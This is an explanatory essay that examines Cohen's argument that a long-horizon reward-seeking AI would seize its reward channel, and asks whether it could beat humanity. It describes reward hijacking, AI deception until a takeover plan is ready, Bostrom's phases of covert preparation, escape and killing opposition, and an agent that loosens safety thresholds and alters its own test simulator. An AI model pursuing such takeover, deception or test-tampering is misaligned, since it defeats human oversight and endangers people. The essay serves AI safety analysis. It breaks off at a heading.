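# Whether an advanced reward-seeking agent could win a contest against humanity

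## The claim and where it comes from

A reward-seeking agent is an AI system that chooses its actions to maximise the reward signal it expects to receive over the long term. Some theorists argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would seize control of the signal and shut people out of it. Michael Cohen, who developed the argument at the University of Oxford with several co-authors, defends both the claim that the agent would have good reason to take over its own reward and the claim that it would win if people tried to stop it. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need separate support because an agent could have good reason to start a conflict and still lose.

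### Reward and long-term planning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which software learns from experience which actions bring reward. Cohen's article for The Conversation traces the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to divide two untested treatments among a population of patients to cure as many as possible. Choosing a treatment was the action, and a cure was the reward. The only way to learn which treatment was better was to treat people and observe the results. An artificial agent also learns by acting. It observes what happens and what reward it receives, and builds a world-model, an account of how its actions lead to later observations and rewards. It then picks the actions that the model predicts will bring the most reward.

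Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe how a reward-seeking agent might be built to do any task people set it. The designers construct a reward signal to express their satisfaction, write an algorithm that learns to maximise expected reward, and make sure that the agent can earn more reward by doing the intended task than in any other way. The last requirement matters most because the agent pursues the task only as a means to reward.

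How far ahead the agent looks matters a great deal. In simplified notation, an agent at time *t* looks for the policy (its rule for choosing actions) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_m\,\right]$$

where *r* is the reward at each time step, *m* is the last step that counts, and the expectation comes from the agent's world-model. When *m* is only a few steps away the agent is short-sighted, or "myopic", and schemes that take years are useless to it. When *m* is millions of steps away, nearly all the reward at stake lies in the future, and anything that might one day cut off the supply matters now.

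The argument concerns reward-seeking agents that plan for the long term. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers already use reinforcement learning to train most leading AI systems, but Cohen has much more capable planners in mind. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he called it plausible, though not particularly likely, that such agents are another 80 years off.

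### The takeover problem

The designers' last requirement fails if the agent can get at the reward itself. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter wrote in 2019 that an agent that managed to take over the world "in the conventional sense", and to neutralise every intelligent threat to its position, including people, could give itself maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. No honest task could yield more reward. They call this reward hijacking and regard it as correct conduct for a reward maximiser, not a malfunction.

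They connect it with two older ideas. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Here the regularity is that reward goes with finished tasks. The instrumental convergence thesis, which they take from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, holds that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, because power makes arbitrary goals easier to achieve. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, study the narrower question of when tampering with the reward process becomes a means to an agent's goal.

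The 2019 paper's main result is a theoretical design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, that would avoid the problem. The agent's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, the agent maximises reward only within the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. The episode's rewards are final before any scheme could reach the outside world, so the agent gains nothing from power there.

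Even this design has a gap. The agent might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that tampers with the memory cell where the computer stores the reward. The agent could not tell from its past whether reward is the number the operator gives or the number the computer holds. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter closed the gap with a mathematical penalty on world-models that need a lot of memory to represent what happens outside the room during an episode. Their safety proof assumes that the dangerous models need more of this memory.

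They write that an ordinary agent, outside any box, has an incentive to gain arbitrary power and intervene in its reward "if such a thing is possible to make probable". *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) kept this qualification two years later. It leaves open whether the agent could succeed, and the safety theorem cannot settle that question because it concerns the boxed agent.

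### The magic box and the camera

The ambiguity about the memory cell is central to a later paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). The paper describes an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always correctly measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This assumption sets aside the difficulty of measuring what people care about. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The hope is that the agent will learn how to make the world better.

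After a while, two models explain the agent's history of rewards equally well. On the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, which places the source of reward closer to the agent's own computer, reward equals the number that the camera sees. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so no amount of data can show which model is right. But an agent that believes the distal model would try to get more reward by improving the world, while one that believes the proximal model would only need to control the camera's view.

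The agent can settle the matter with a sheet of paper. It writes a number on the sheet, puts it in front of the camera and checks the reward. The reward matches the number on the sheet because the computer receives whatever number the camera reads. The distal model's prediction was therefore wrong, and from then on the agent works to keep the camera pointed at a 1. The paper's abstract makes the general point that when people send a reward to show that something satisfied them, the agent may conclude that the sending itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

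One of the podcast's hosts suggested training the agent out of this by holding up sheets of paper during training and telling it that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that telling the agent requires another signal, such as a button that someone presses, and that the proximal model is easily amended so that reward is what the camera sees unless the button is down. He allowed that enough complications of this sort might make the proximal model so cumbersome that the agent never considers it, and he wanted people to investigate.

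The camera stands in for any *reward channel*, the physical process that delivers reward to the agent. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person onto a sensor that detects smiles. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a bear cub is taught tricks with fish as the reward, which works until the cub is a grizzly and finds that it can take the fish out of the trainer's hand.

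### The six assumptions

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne base the argument on six assumptions, which use three technical terms. An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some explanations over others before seeing the data. An action space is the range of actions available to an agent. A suboptimal agent, such as a person, does not always choose the best available action.

| | Assumption | Step it supports |
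|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent will do at least human-level hypothesis generation about the workings of an unknown environment. | The agent thinks of the camera explanation as well as the box explanation. |
| 2 | An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding. | It treats finding out which explanation is right as worth some effort. |
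| 3 | An advanced agent is not likely to have a large inductive bias against the proximal model in favour of the distal one. | It does not dismiss the camera explanation before testing it. |
| 4 | The cost of experimenting to tell the two models apart is small according to both. | It runs the test, and then aims to control what the camera sees. |
| 5 | If we cannot conceivably find theoretical arguments that rule an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough action space. | Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward. |
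| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal agent in a game, if winning is possible. | It carries that course through although people resist. |

Assumptions 1 to 4 give the agent its motive, but Cohen describes agents that would violate some of them. A program that has only ever played chess would violate the third, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving planet Earth and a computer that keeps score. A very short-sighted agent would violate the fourth, because when only the next five rewards count, an experiment uses up too many of them. Cohen has also designed an agent, on paper, that violates the second. He expects none of these exceptions to arise reliably unless developers aim for them, and he thinks that economically useful work in the real world favours agents that satisfy all four assumptions.

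Critics such as the AI researcher Alex Turner argue that reward may only shape a system during training, without ever becoming its goal. Cohen replies that an agent that must work out what counts as success as it goes, as in an unfamiliar video game, cannot excel without deliberately pursuing reward.

Assumptions 5 and 6 support the claim that the agent would succeed, and Cohen defends them mainly by appealing to how advanced the agent is supposed to be. Assumption 5 also helps explain the agent's motive, because an agent that saw no route to lasting control would have little reason to start a contest.

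The list concerns agents with learned goals, of which reinforcement learning agents are only the clearest example. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in sufficiently capable agents, and propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents.

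### Why a contest follows

Suppose that the agent has its sheet of paper in place. It still could not leave people alone, because its goal is to keep the 1 there for as long as its horizon runs, and people are among the things that could take it away. They built the machine to do something useful, and they would switch it off if they found it pointed at a piece of paper. The interviewers asked Cohen about a similar shortcut, in which the agent simply rewrites its own code or memory to register perfect reward. He answered that it might do this, but that it would not be enough. A machine that did only this could expect to be shut down the next day, and one day of perfect reward adds little to the total for an agent that counts rewards over a million years.

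The conflict extends to energy because more energy can always provide a little more protection for the camera. The hazards listed in The Conversation range from asteroids and cosmic rays to "meddling humans". Cohen gives the example of an agent that can cut the risk of its reward being interrupted from one in a million to one in ten million. A person would consider that gain too small to justify a power station, but the agent's objective contains no term for waste, so it takes the improvement and looks for the next one. People also need energy to grow food. In remarks that appear in Futurism's *We're Doomed*, Cohen said that he would be extremely uncertain what would happen with infinite resources, but that finite resources make the competition unavoidable.

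Cohen weakens one step of the argument by conceding that an agent already almost certain of its reward would avoid untried actions, such as taking its own computer apart, because something might go wrong. A war with humanity is also untried, so the agent has reason to provoke one only if it expects to be safer afterwards than if it kept quiet.

The chance of winning that a reward-seeking agent needs before it will start a fight depends on the size of the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent with two options. It can make ten paperclips for a reward of ten, or it can use its own input terminal to enter a new reward function that gives it 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If people would fight to prevent the second option, the agent starts the fight even if it estimates its chance of winning at only 1%, because a hundredth of that reward is still far more than ten.

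The magic box caps reward at 1, which changes when fighting is worthwhile. If good behaviour would bring an average reward of 0.6 for as long as the agent runs, victory would bring 1 and defeat would bring 0, then fighting is the better choice only if the chance of victory is above 60%. With worse odds, the agent does better to behave well and wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts such waiting, with deception until the agent has a workable plan. In either case, the agent's eagerness to fight is little evidence of its strength.

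### What would count as winning

*The contest*, then, is the struggle that follows if the agent tries to secure its reward channel and people try to stop it. The agent *wins* if it reaches a lasting position in which people can no longer shut it off or interfere with its reward. This is close to what the 2022 paper describes. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, quotes it as saying that securing reward over many time steps would require removing humanity's capacity to interfere, "perhaps forcefully". (The headline's label needs correcting. Hutter also worked at DeepMind, but the company denied any involvement in the research, as Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* makes plain in its title.)

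An agent could win without causing human extinction. People could survive, in reduced circumstances, under an agent they could not switch off, though Cohen thinks extinction would follow because the agent would go on to take the energy that people live on. Extinction would not guarantee a win either, since an agent that killed everyone and then stopped running when the electricity failed would have secured almost no reward. To win, the agent needs a hold on its reward that people cannot break. It does not need to dominate everything from the start, as in Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

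The question is conditional: if an advanced agent sought reward and acted on that motive, would it win a contest against humanity? The answer doesn't depend on how likely an agent is to have the motive. Cohen's side has generally been open about this condition. In The Conversation, the conclusion that no energy would remain for people rests on two assumptions: that it is "possible for an agent to gain so much power", and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans head to head. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* grants that AI may not yet have the intelligence or the range of possible actions to overpower humanity, and warns only against relying on that to last.

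## The view that winning follows from being advanced enough

Cohen argues mostly about the agent's motive and says comparatively little about whether it would win. On the Hear This Idea podcast, he stated Assumption 6, said that it "seems pretty clear to me", and moved on to what the agent and people would be fighting over. How clear the assumption is depends on what "sufficiently advanced" means, and as Cohen uses the term, the assumption is close to true by definition.

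### Cohen's case for the two premises

Cohen reasons that if an agent can take enough kinds of action, some scheme for taking over the world probably exists, and a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to find it. People may try to stop the scheme, but if the agent is smarter than they are, they will probably fail. Assumption 5 covers the existence of the scheme, and Assumption 6 covers its success against people who resist.

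Cohen does not think taking over the world is easy, and he agreed when one of the podcast's hosts remarked that large groups of people had tried and failed. He also thinks anything less than a takeover would not help a reward-seeking agent, because people would shut it off.

Assumption 5 rests on Cohen's view that anyone who says an extremely advanced agent cannot achieve something has to show it for the setting in question. That means showing that none of the vast number of possible sequences of actions would achieve it. Cohen thinks this might be possible for his own boxed design, with its sealed room. It is much harder for an agent that trades, writes and operates machinery in the open.

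*Rich domain*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, contains a similar idea. It defines a domain as rich relative to our intelligence if we cannot search through all the best strategies in it and its known workings do not let us easily set absolute limits on what a strategist could achieve. Its examples range from noughts and crosses under its logical rules alone, through chess and Go, to the human brain, the internet and the real world.

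To call the real world rich in this sense is to admit ignorance about what can happen in it. Cohen goes further and infers that what we cannot rule out is probably possible. This inference needs care, because nobody has proved that White cannot force a win in chess, but that is no reason to believe that White can. The example does not refute Cohen's wording, because he asks whether we could *conceivably* find an argument against the achievement. Chess has finitely many positions, so a complete analysis is conceivable even if no computer ever finishes it.

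The real world has no complete set of rules to analyse, so almost any ambition that breaks no law of physics passes Cohen's test, including ambitions that conflict with one another. Perhaps no theoretical argument could rule out either an agent gaining permanent control of its reward or a human defence that stops every such agent. These cannot both be possible, so the test is not a reliable guide to what is probable when two sides want opposite things.

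### What his credences mean

Cohen has estimated how likely each premise is to fail. He gives a 15% probability that Assumption 5 fails for at least 10% of the agents he has in mind, and a 5% probability that Assumption 6 fails for at least 1% of them. These estimates apply only to extremely advanced agents whose operators make no effort to avoid his six assumptions. He also takes it as given that at least ten groups run such agents.

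Neither number is the probability that people would win. The 5% figure leaves a 95% probability that Assumption 6 holds for more than 99% of these agents. If developers ran a thousand of them, Cohen would be 95% confident that fewer than ten were exceptions.

The probability that an assumption fails depends on how large a share of the agents it has to fail for. For Assumption 3, Cohen gives a 25% probability of failure in at least 35% of the agents, 10% in at least 75%, and 3% in at least 90%. He gives only one figure for Assumption 6, but the probability that it fails for half the agents can be no higher than 5% and is presumably much lower.

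He also deliberately skewed the numbers towards optimism. Each is a probability of good news that he was prepared to defend against someone more hopeful, and he warned readers not to treat them as his real beliefs. His actual doubt about Assumption 6 is therefore less than 5%.

He explains the 15% for Assumption 5, which looks like a larger concession, by saying that some developers might adopt the boxed design for their own purposes. The figure therefore mostly reflects how developers might contain their agents, and has little bearing on whether an unboxed agent would find a way to win.

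Cohen's tally gives humanity at most a 61% chance of survival. Laws or other human action that stops anyone deploying dangerous agents accounts for 48 points. Another 3 come from the chance that fewer than ten careless developers of such agents ever exist, and the last 10 from the chance that every such agent happens to violate at least one assumption. The tally includes no points for people fighting and defeating an agent that satisfies all six assumptions.

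### Four meanings of "sufficiently advanced"

That entry is missing because Cohen defines a sufficiently advanced AI as one that could take over the world if it wanted to. Such an agent must be able to withstand every attempt to shut it off after people notice that something is wrong. He reasons that if people cannot destroy it even with conventional weapons, it must have taken over the strategically important infrastructure. He expects human-level AI to pose no existential danger, except by helping to build something more capable.

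Other writers set the threshold without mentioning a takeover. In 2007 the computer scientist Shane Legg and Cohen's co-author Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of *universal intelligence*:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent's policy. Each μ is an environment, which determines how likely each observation and reward is after each action. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. *V* is the policy's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so the factor 2 to the power of −*K*(μ) gives simpler environments more weight. The score Υ is the weighted sum of *V* over all environments in *E*.

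An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one that needs a 40-bit program has a weight of about one in a trillion. A world with eight billion people who react to the agent would presumably need a far longer program. An agent could lose every contest in such worlds and its score would hardly change. High universal intelligence is evidence of a general ability to learn and plan, but it does not guarantee that an agent would beat humanity.

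In *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on the website Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines an agent as efficient relative to you if it never makes an error that you can systematically predict in advance. You can't foresee the direction of any bias in its estimates, and you can't think of a strategy that would serve its preferences better than its own. He writes that an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is "almost surely superintelligent".

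If any person could think of a winning plan for such an agent, the agent would do at least as well as that plan. But it might be in a position from which nobody could win. The best chess engine will lose if it has only a king against a competent player's king and queen. It is still efficient, because no human could have done better from that position.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition alone does not imply that a superintelligence would win a contest against humanity, though Bostrom also makes a wider argument about the advantage it would have. No person has ever taken over the world, so an agent could greatly exceed human performance at world conquest and still fail. The word "virtually" also allows exceptions, and resisting a united humanity might be one.

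Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* acknowledges that "advanced agent" has no neat definition, because an AI could be powerful in several different ways. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* identifies the abilities that matter in a contest, including persuasion, coalition building, and the ability to plan and gather resources over years. It predicts that existential risks will not arise before agents match people at these skills, but probably will soon after. Cohen's claim is narrower, because it does not cover agents that are merely as intelligent as Einstein.

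### The charge of circularity

With Cohen's definition substituted in, Assumption 6 is roughly the claim that an agent that could take over the world if it wanted to can probably beat people, if winning is possible. This is almost impossible to deny, but it is also almost uninformative, because it doesn't help us decide whether such an agent will ever exist.

Cohen accepts most of this. He says that Assumption 6 is effectively the claim that his concept of a dangerously advanced AI is coherent. In his view, someone who finds the concept coherent but thinks such an AI will never arrive should raise the 3% for a shortage of careless developers, rather than change the estimate for Assumption 6. That 3% includes the possibility that technology stalls after human-level AI.

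Cohen's reply preserves the argument's logic but makes it depend heavily on the 3%. He supports that figure by pointing to the world's billions of people and enormous wealth. These are good reasons to expect that someone will try to build an extremely capable agent, but not that the agent could withstand an army. Under his definition, an agent that could not withstand one would not count as sufficiently advanced. A sceptic who doubts that any machine could withstand an army is disputing the main point of the contest, and a heading about careless developers is an odd place for that dispute.

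The definition also makes it easy to switch between different thresholds for "advanced". Assumption 1 requires only that an agent match people at forming hypotheses. It could do that, and have the motive to seize its reward, long before it could defeat anyone. Cohen acknowledged on the podcast that the advancement he has in mind could be "quite a bit more advanced than we are". If the threshold is high enough to make Assumption 6 safe, we need a separate reason to think that anyone will reach it. Assumption 6 itself needs evidence if the threshold is low enough that developers will plausibly reach it, because it is then a prediction about what such an agent could do.

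Cohen also makes the prediction. He seriously doubts that very advanced agents would have any difficulty outwitting people in a game for control of resources and infrastructure. This is a claim about the world that could turn out to be false, so the near-certainty that comes with the definition should not extend to it.

Some strong ideas of superhuman AI lead to contradictions, so it is also fair to ask whether the concept is coherent. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, considers an AI that scores at least as well as a representative person in every game, scores better in at least one, and never plays worse than the average human. He proves that no such AI can exist if the person can read its code, responds to it as well as possible, and has a mind that the AI cannot copy.

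The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop. The total payoff grows whenever someone continues, but each player does best by stopping shortly before the other would. If both players reason backwards from the last move, the first one stops at once. In experiments, most people continue for a while and earn more, so an AI that stopped immediately would do worse than the average person. An AI that is willing to continue must have some plan for when to stop, and a person who has read its code can exploit that plan.

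An AI that nobody can outscore at anything may be impossible, but Cohen's concept of an AI that could defeat people as they actually are avoids this contradiction. Assumption 6 concerns opponents who are not perfectly rational, and Ismail notes that his result fails without the rationality condition, as it does if people cannot read the code. Coming out slightly behind in a game that benefits both players is also very different from losing control of the world.

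### What "if winning is possible" means

Noughts and crosses shows why the last clause of Assumption 6 matters. The game always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so no agent, however intelligent, has a strategy that guarantees a win from an empty board.

It can still beat a player who makes a mistake. Suppose the agent puts a cross in the top left corner. The only safe reply is the centre. If the opponent plays top middle instead, the agent takes the centre and threatens to complete the diagonal, so the opponent must block at the bottom right. The agent then plays middle left. It now threatens to complete both the left column and the middle row, and the opponent can block only one.

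An opponent who picks squares at random will therefore make a losing first reply seven times out of eight, while a careful adult never will. The agent is equally skilled in both cases, but its chance of winning is at least 87.5% against the random opponent and zero against the adult.

So "winning is possible" can mean two things. Let *a* stand for a strategy of the agent's, *h* for a strategy that people might use, and *ĥ* for the strategy they would actually use, mistakes included. A forced win and a win that depends on mistakes are then different conditions:

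$$\text{forced win:}\quad \exists a\ \forall h:\ a \text{ beats } h$$

$$\text{win through mistakes:}\quad \exists a:\ a \text{ probably beats } \hat{h}$$

If the agent has a forced win, Assumption 6 requires only that it find the strategy and follow it. Ismail mentions Hex, a board game in which the first player can force a win, while researchers have shown that checkers is a draw with perfect play. But the advantage in Hex comes from moving first, so a perfect player who moves second will lose to a perfect player who moves first, however intelligent the two are in other respects.

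Nobody has shown that an agent would have a forced win against humanity, and Cohen does not claim that it would. He describes people as suboptimal, which suggests that he expects the agent to win through their mistakes. But a player can make suboptimal moves throughout a game and still draw, as long as none of them is bad enough to lose. The outcome therefore depends on whether people would make mistakes that serious, and whether the agent could exploit them before people corrected them.

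Assumption 5 is meant to show that winning is possible. Without it, the condition in Assumption 6 might never be met, so Assumption 6 would not support the conclusion. The two premises also have to use "possible" in the same sense. If Assumption 5 shows only that some sequence of events ends with the agent in control, then winning at noughts and crosses is possible in the same sense, because some sequences of moves end with three crosses in a row, but this doesn't help anyone beat a careful adult. Assumption 5 has to show that the agent has a course of action that would work against people who are trying to stop it.

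Cohen expects the agent's rich choice of actions to make winning possible. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates this with a game of chess between two players in a room. One player could annoy the other, bribe them with candy, swap pieces while they look away, drug them or shoot them. A player could still do any of these from a lost position on the board. Similarly, an agent that cannot win at noughts and crosses by placing crosses might win by persuading its opponent to resign.

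A wider range of possible actions gives the agent more ways to win, but it usually gives people more ways to stop the agent too. For example, a person who is losing at chess to a computer can unplug it. The wider range therefore makes it harder to prove either that the agent would lose or that it would win.

### Learning the game while playing it once

Board games are easier for an agent than the real world in another respect. A program such as AlphaGo is given the rules of Go and can practise against itself as often as its designers like. In the real world, an agent will have to learn how things work as it acts, because no one can give it the rules. "I don't have a program for the real world", Cohen told Hear This Idea. As an example of competent learning, he described an agent that plays each new video game 50 times and uses the first few runs to find out what earns reward.

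An agent could not learn to win a contest with humanity by trial and error, because people would shut it off after a failed attempt.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out that much research on reinforcement learning assumes an agent can get from any situation back to any other, so that every mistake is recoverable. They drop this assumption and ask what happens to an agent that is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up.

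They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" here means that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction. For an agent in the real world, this would mean a huge loss of ordinary abilities.

The proof begins with a possibility that the agent can never dismiss. Suppose that it has tried some risky course of action a hundred times without benefit. In one imaginable environment, everything so far would have looked exactly the same, and the hundred-and-first attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every environment cannot ignore this one, so it keeps trying. The same reasoning applies to every course of action, including ones that might destroy it. If each attempt carries a probability of destruction of at least ε, then its chance of surviving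 *n* attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which shrinks towards zero. With ε at 1%, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%.

The theorem assumes a condition called No Heaven, under which no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen's reward-seeking agent is fighting for something close to such lasting reward, so the condition may well fail in a world where the agent can win. Cohen and colleagues add, however, that their conclusion covers every asymptotically optimal agent designed so far, whether or not the condition holds, because those agents keep trying everything.

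A more cautious agent may avoid their fate. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score on the measure of universal intelligence that he and Legg proposed. AIXI weighs the expected benefit of each experiment against the expected loss, and it may at some point decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height, and he sensibly never tried it.

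They give a numerical example of an agent that stops exploring. The agent can choose a safe action that always pays 0.5, or a gamble that pays nothing until some unknown moment and pays 1 from then on. The agent gives a 50% probability to the moment never coming, and a 25% probability to its having come already. It also discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. One early try at the gamble has an expected value of

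$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

which beats the safe 0.5. But suppose it tries the gamble at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the moment will never come is now at least 102/103, another try is worth at most about 0.455, and the agent sticks to the safe action from then on.

In this example, an agent whose gamble fails loses only one step's reward, but in a contest with people it would lose all the reward that came afterwards. If we change the example so that one failure ends all reward, the first try is worth only 0.25. Waiting does not help enough, since the probability that the gamble has begun to yield reward rises over time but never reaches one half. This agent never tries the gamble, even though it would have had a good chance of succeeding.

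None of this proves that a reward-seeking agent would lose. The theorem concerns agents that must do well in every possible environment over unlimited time, and Cohen's agent could learn a lot about people without attacking them, by reading military history, running simulations and watching how people respond to small provocations. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find experiments that risk little in most situations, and putting the sheet of paper in front of the camera risked very little. A low-risk way to test whether people could retake a power station is harder to think of, because the informative experiment is to seize one.

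Cohen and colleagues propose their own agent for safe exploration, Mentee, which defers to a mentor whenever it would learn enough from doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor. An agent that hoped to defeat humanity could not rely on this guarantee, because no available mentor has done that. It would have to work out an untried plan from indirect evidence and get it right the first time. Assumption 6, read as a prediction, includes the claim that the agent could do this.

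### A model without an opponent

More recent mathematical work might seem to fill the gap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions almost any fixed goal defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. In the paper's model, a designer has preferences about outcomes but can convey only limited information about them to an agent. The agent receives an imperfect version of those preferences and picks the policy that best satisfies that version.

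People appear in the model only as the designer, who specifies the goal once, before the agent learns about the world, and cannot act again, so the model contains no opponent. The environment is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each outcome for each policy, and the agent knows this rule when it chooses a policy. If people would resist some policy, their resistance must already be part of the rule, and the agent can work out in advance how effective it would be. An agent with that knowledge does not have to learn the game during its only attempt at playing it.

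Marklund and colleagues call an outcome attainable to the extent that an agent who knows the environment could bring it about on purpose. They show that the less attainable each single outcome is, the more information a designer must put into a safe goal. Any one good outcome may turn out to be out of reach, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives. For a coding agent inside a company, they estimate that the list might run to millions or billions of terabytes.

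Their most concrete example involves no struggle either. A utility company asks a coding agent to reduce the number of power outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. A catastrophic blackout becomes likely, and no one ever tries to stop the agent.

Human opposition could still enter the model through one of its conditions. Marklund and colleagues compare the value of the world when the agent acts without any knowledge with its value when a fully informed agent pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences. They expect the second value to be close to zero and the first to be much higher, because a robot that knows nothing would fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world. But if people could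 reliably stop the superintelligent robot, the world would keep most of its value and the gap would be small. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that human resistance would fail when they assume a large gap.

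## The view that superior intelligence gives a decisive advantage

Cohen includes the ability to win in his definition of a sufficiently advanced agent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom attempted the harder task of showing that a superintelligence would end up with power over people. If he is right, we can predict the agent's victory from its intelligence instead of assuming it.

### Bostrom's route from intelligence to power

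Bostrom argues that people dominate other animals because our slightly better mental faculties let us pass on culture better, so a substantially greater intelligence would bring extreme power. Grace (2014) summarises this argument in *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to Bostrom's book for an online reading group. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom expects our fate to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way.

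He then names six skills that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, and calls them superpowers.

| Superpower | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the AI's own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
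| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover |

A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An agent that could out-strategise every government and army working together would already be close to winning, so this definition, like Cohen's, partly assumes the conclusion. The view still needs an argument that an agent could become that capable.

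Bostrom thinks an agent would need only one strong skill to begin with, because it could use that skill to gain the others. An agent that is very good at AI research could give itself better social skills, for example. A member of the reading group suggested other routes: a superhuman persuader could get human researchers to improve it, a good hacker could obtain money to pay for such work, and an agent good at developing technology could sell its inventions.

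Another exchange, in the comments on Grace's guide, suggests where this could stall. One member worried about a trading program that gathered trillions of dollars. A second replied that the world would close the stock markets for good before it tolerated one trader dominating them, and that anyone who wanted shares would have to sign for them in person. Wealth is useful only while other people honour it, and several of the conversions depend on similar cooperation, so the agent has to complete them before people realise what they are for.

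Bostrom's takeover scenario accordingly relies on secrecy. It has four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI takes over most of that work. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and the AI ends the phase strongly superintelligent, perhaps with all six superpowers.
3. **Covert preparation.** It develops a robust long-term plan and hides its intentions so that nobody shuts it off. If it is confined, it escapes.
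4. **Overt implementation.** It no longer needs to hide, and it may start by killing people to remove opposition.

There is hardly any contest in this scenario, because by the time people know they have an opponent, the AI has prepared for whatever they might do. The second phase therefore matters most, since the AI has to pull far ahead while nobody stops it or builds anything comparable. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom likewise claims that we can predict the broad outcome without knowing the AI's methods, but only "in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures that people arranged in advance.

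The AI then has what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological or other lead sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the lead required depends on the opposition. A technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since the winner has to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. A reward-seeking agent has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it gains little from wrecking civilisation if survivors can still reach its power supply.

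An actor with such an advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for several years after the Second World War, but it did not conquer the world. It proposed international control of nuclear technology, and the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Soviet side would be outvoted. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's argument that much of what holds people back in this position would not apply to an artificial system. For example, people are reluctant to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. But an agent whose reward has a ceiling can be just as reluctant. The magic-box agent that already expects an average reward of 0.6 would turn down a fight at even odds.

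Bostrom also describes a "wise singleton sustainability threshold", but it can't help predict who would win a contest because it assumes there are no opponents. A set of abilities exceeds the threshold if a patient, well-coordinated actor who had them and faced no opposition could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low and that human intelligence already exceeds it. He may well be right, in which case the main difficulty for an actor with at least human-level ability is overcoming its opponents.

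### The recent version

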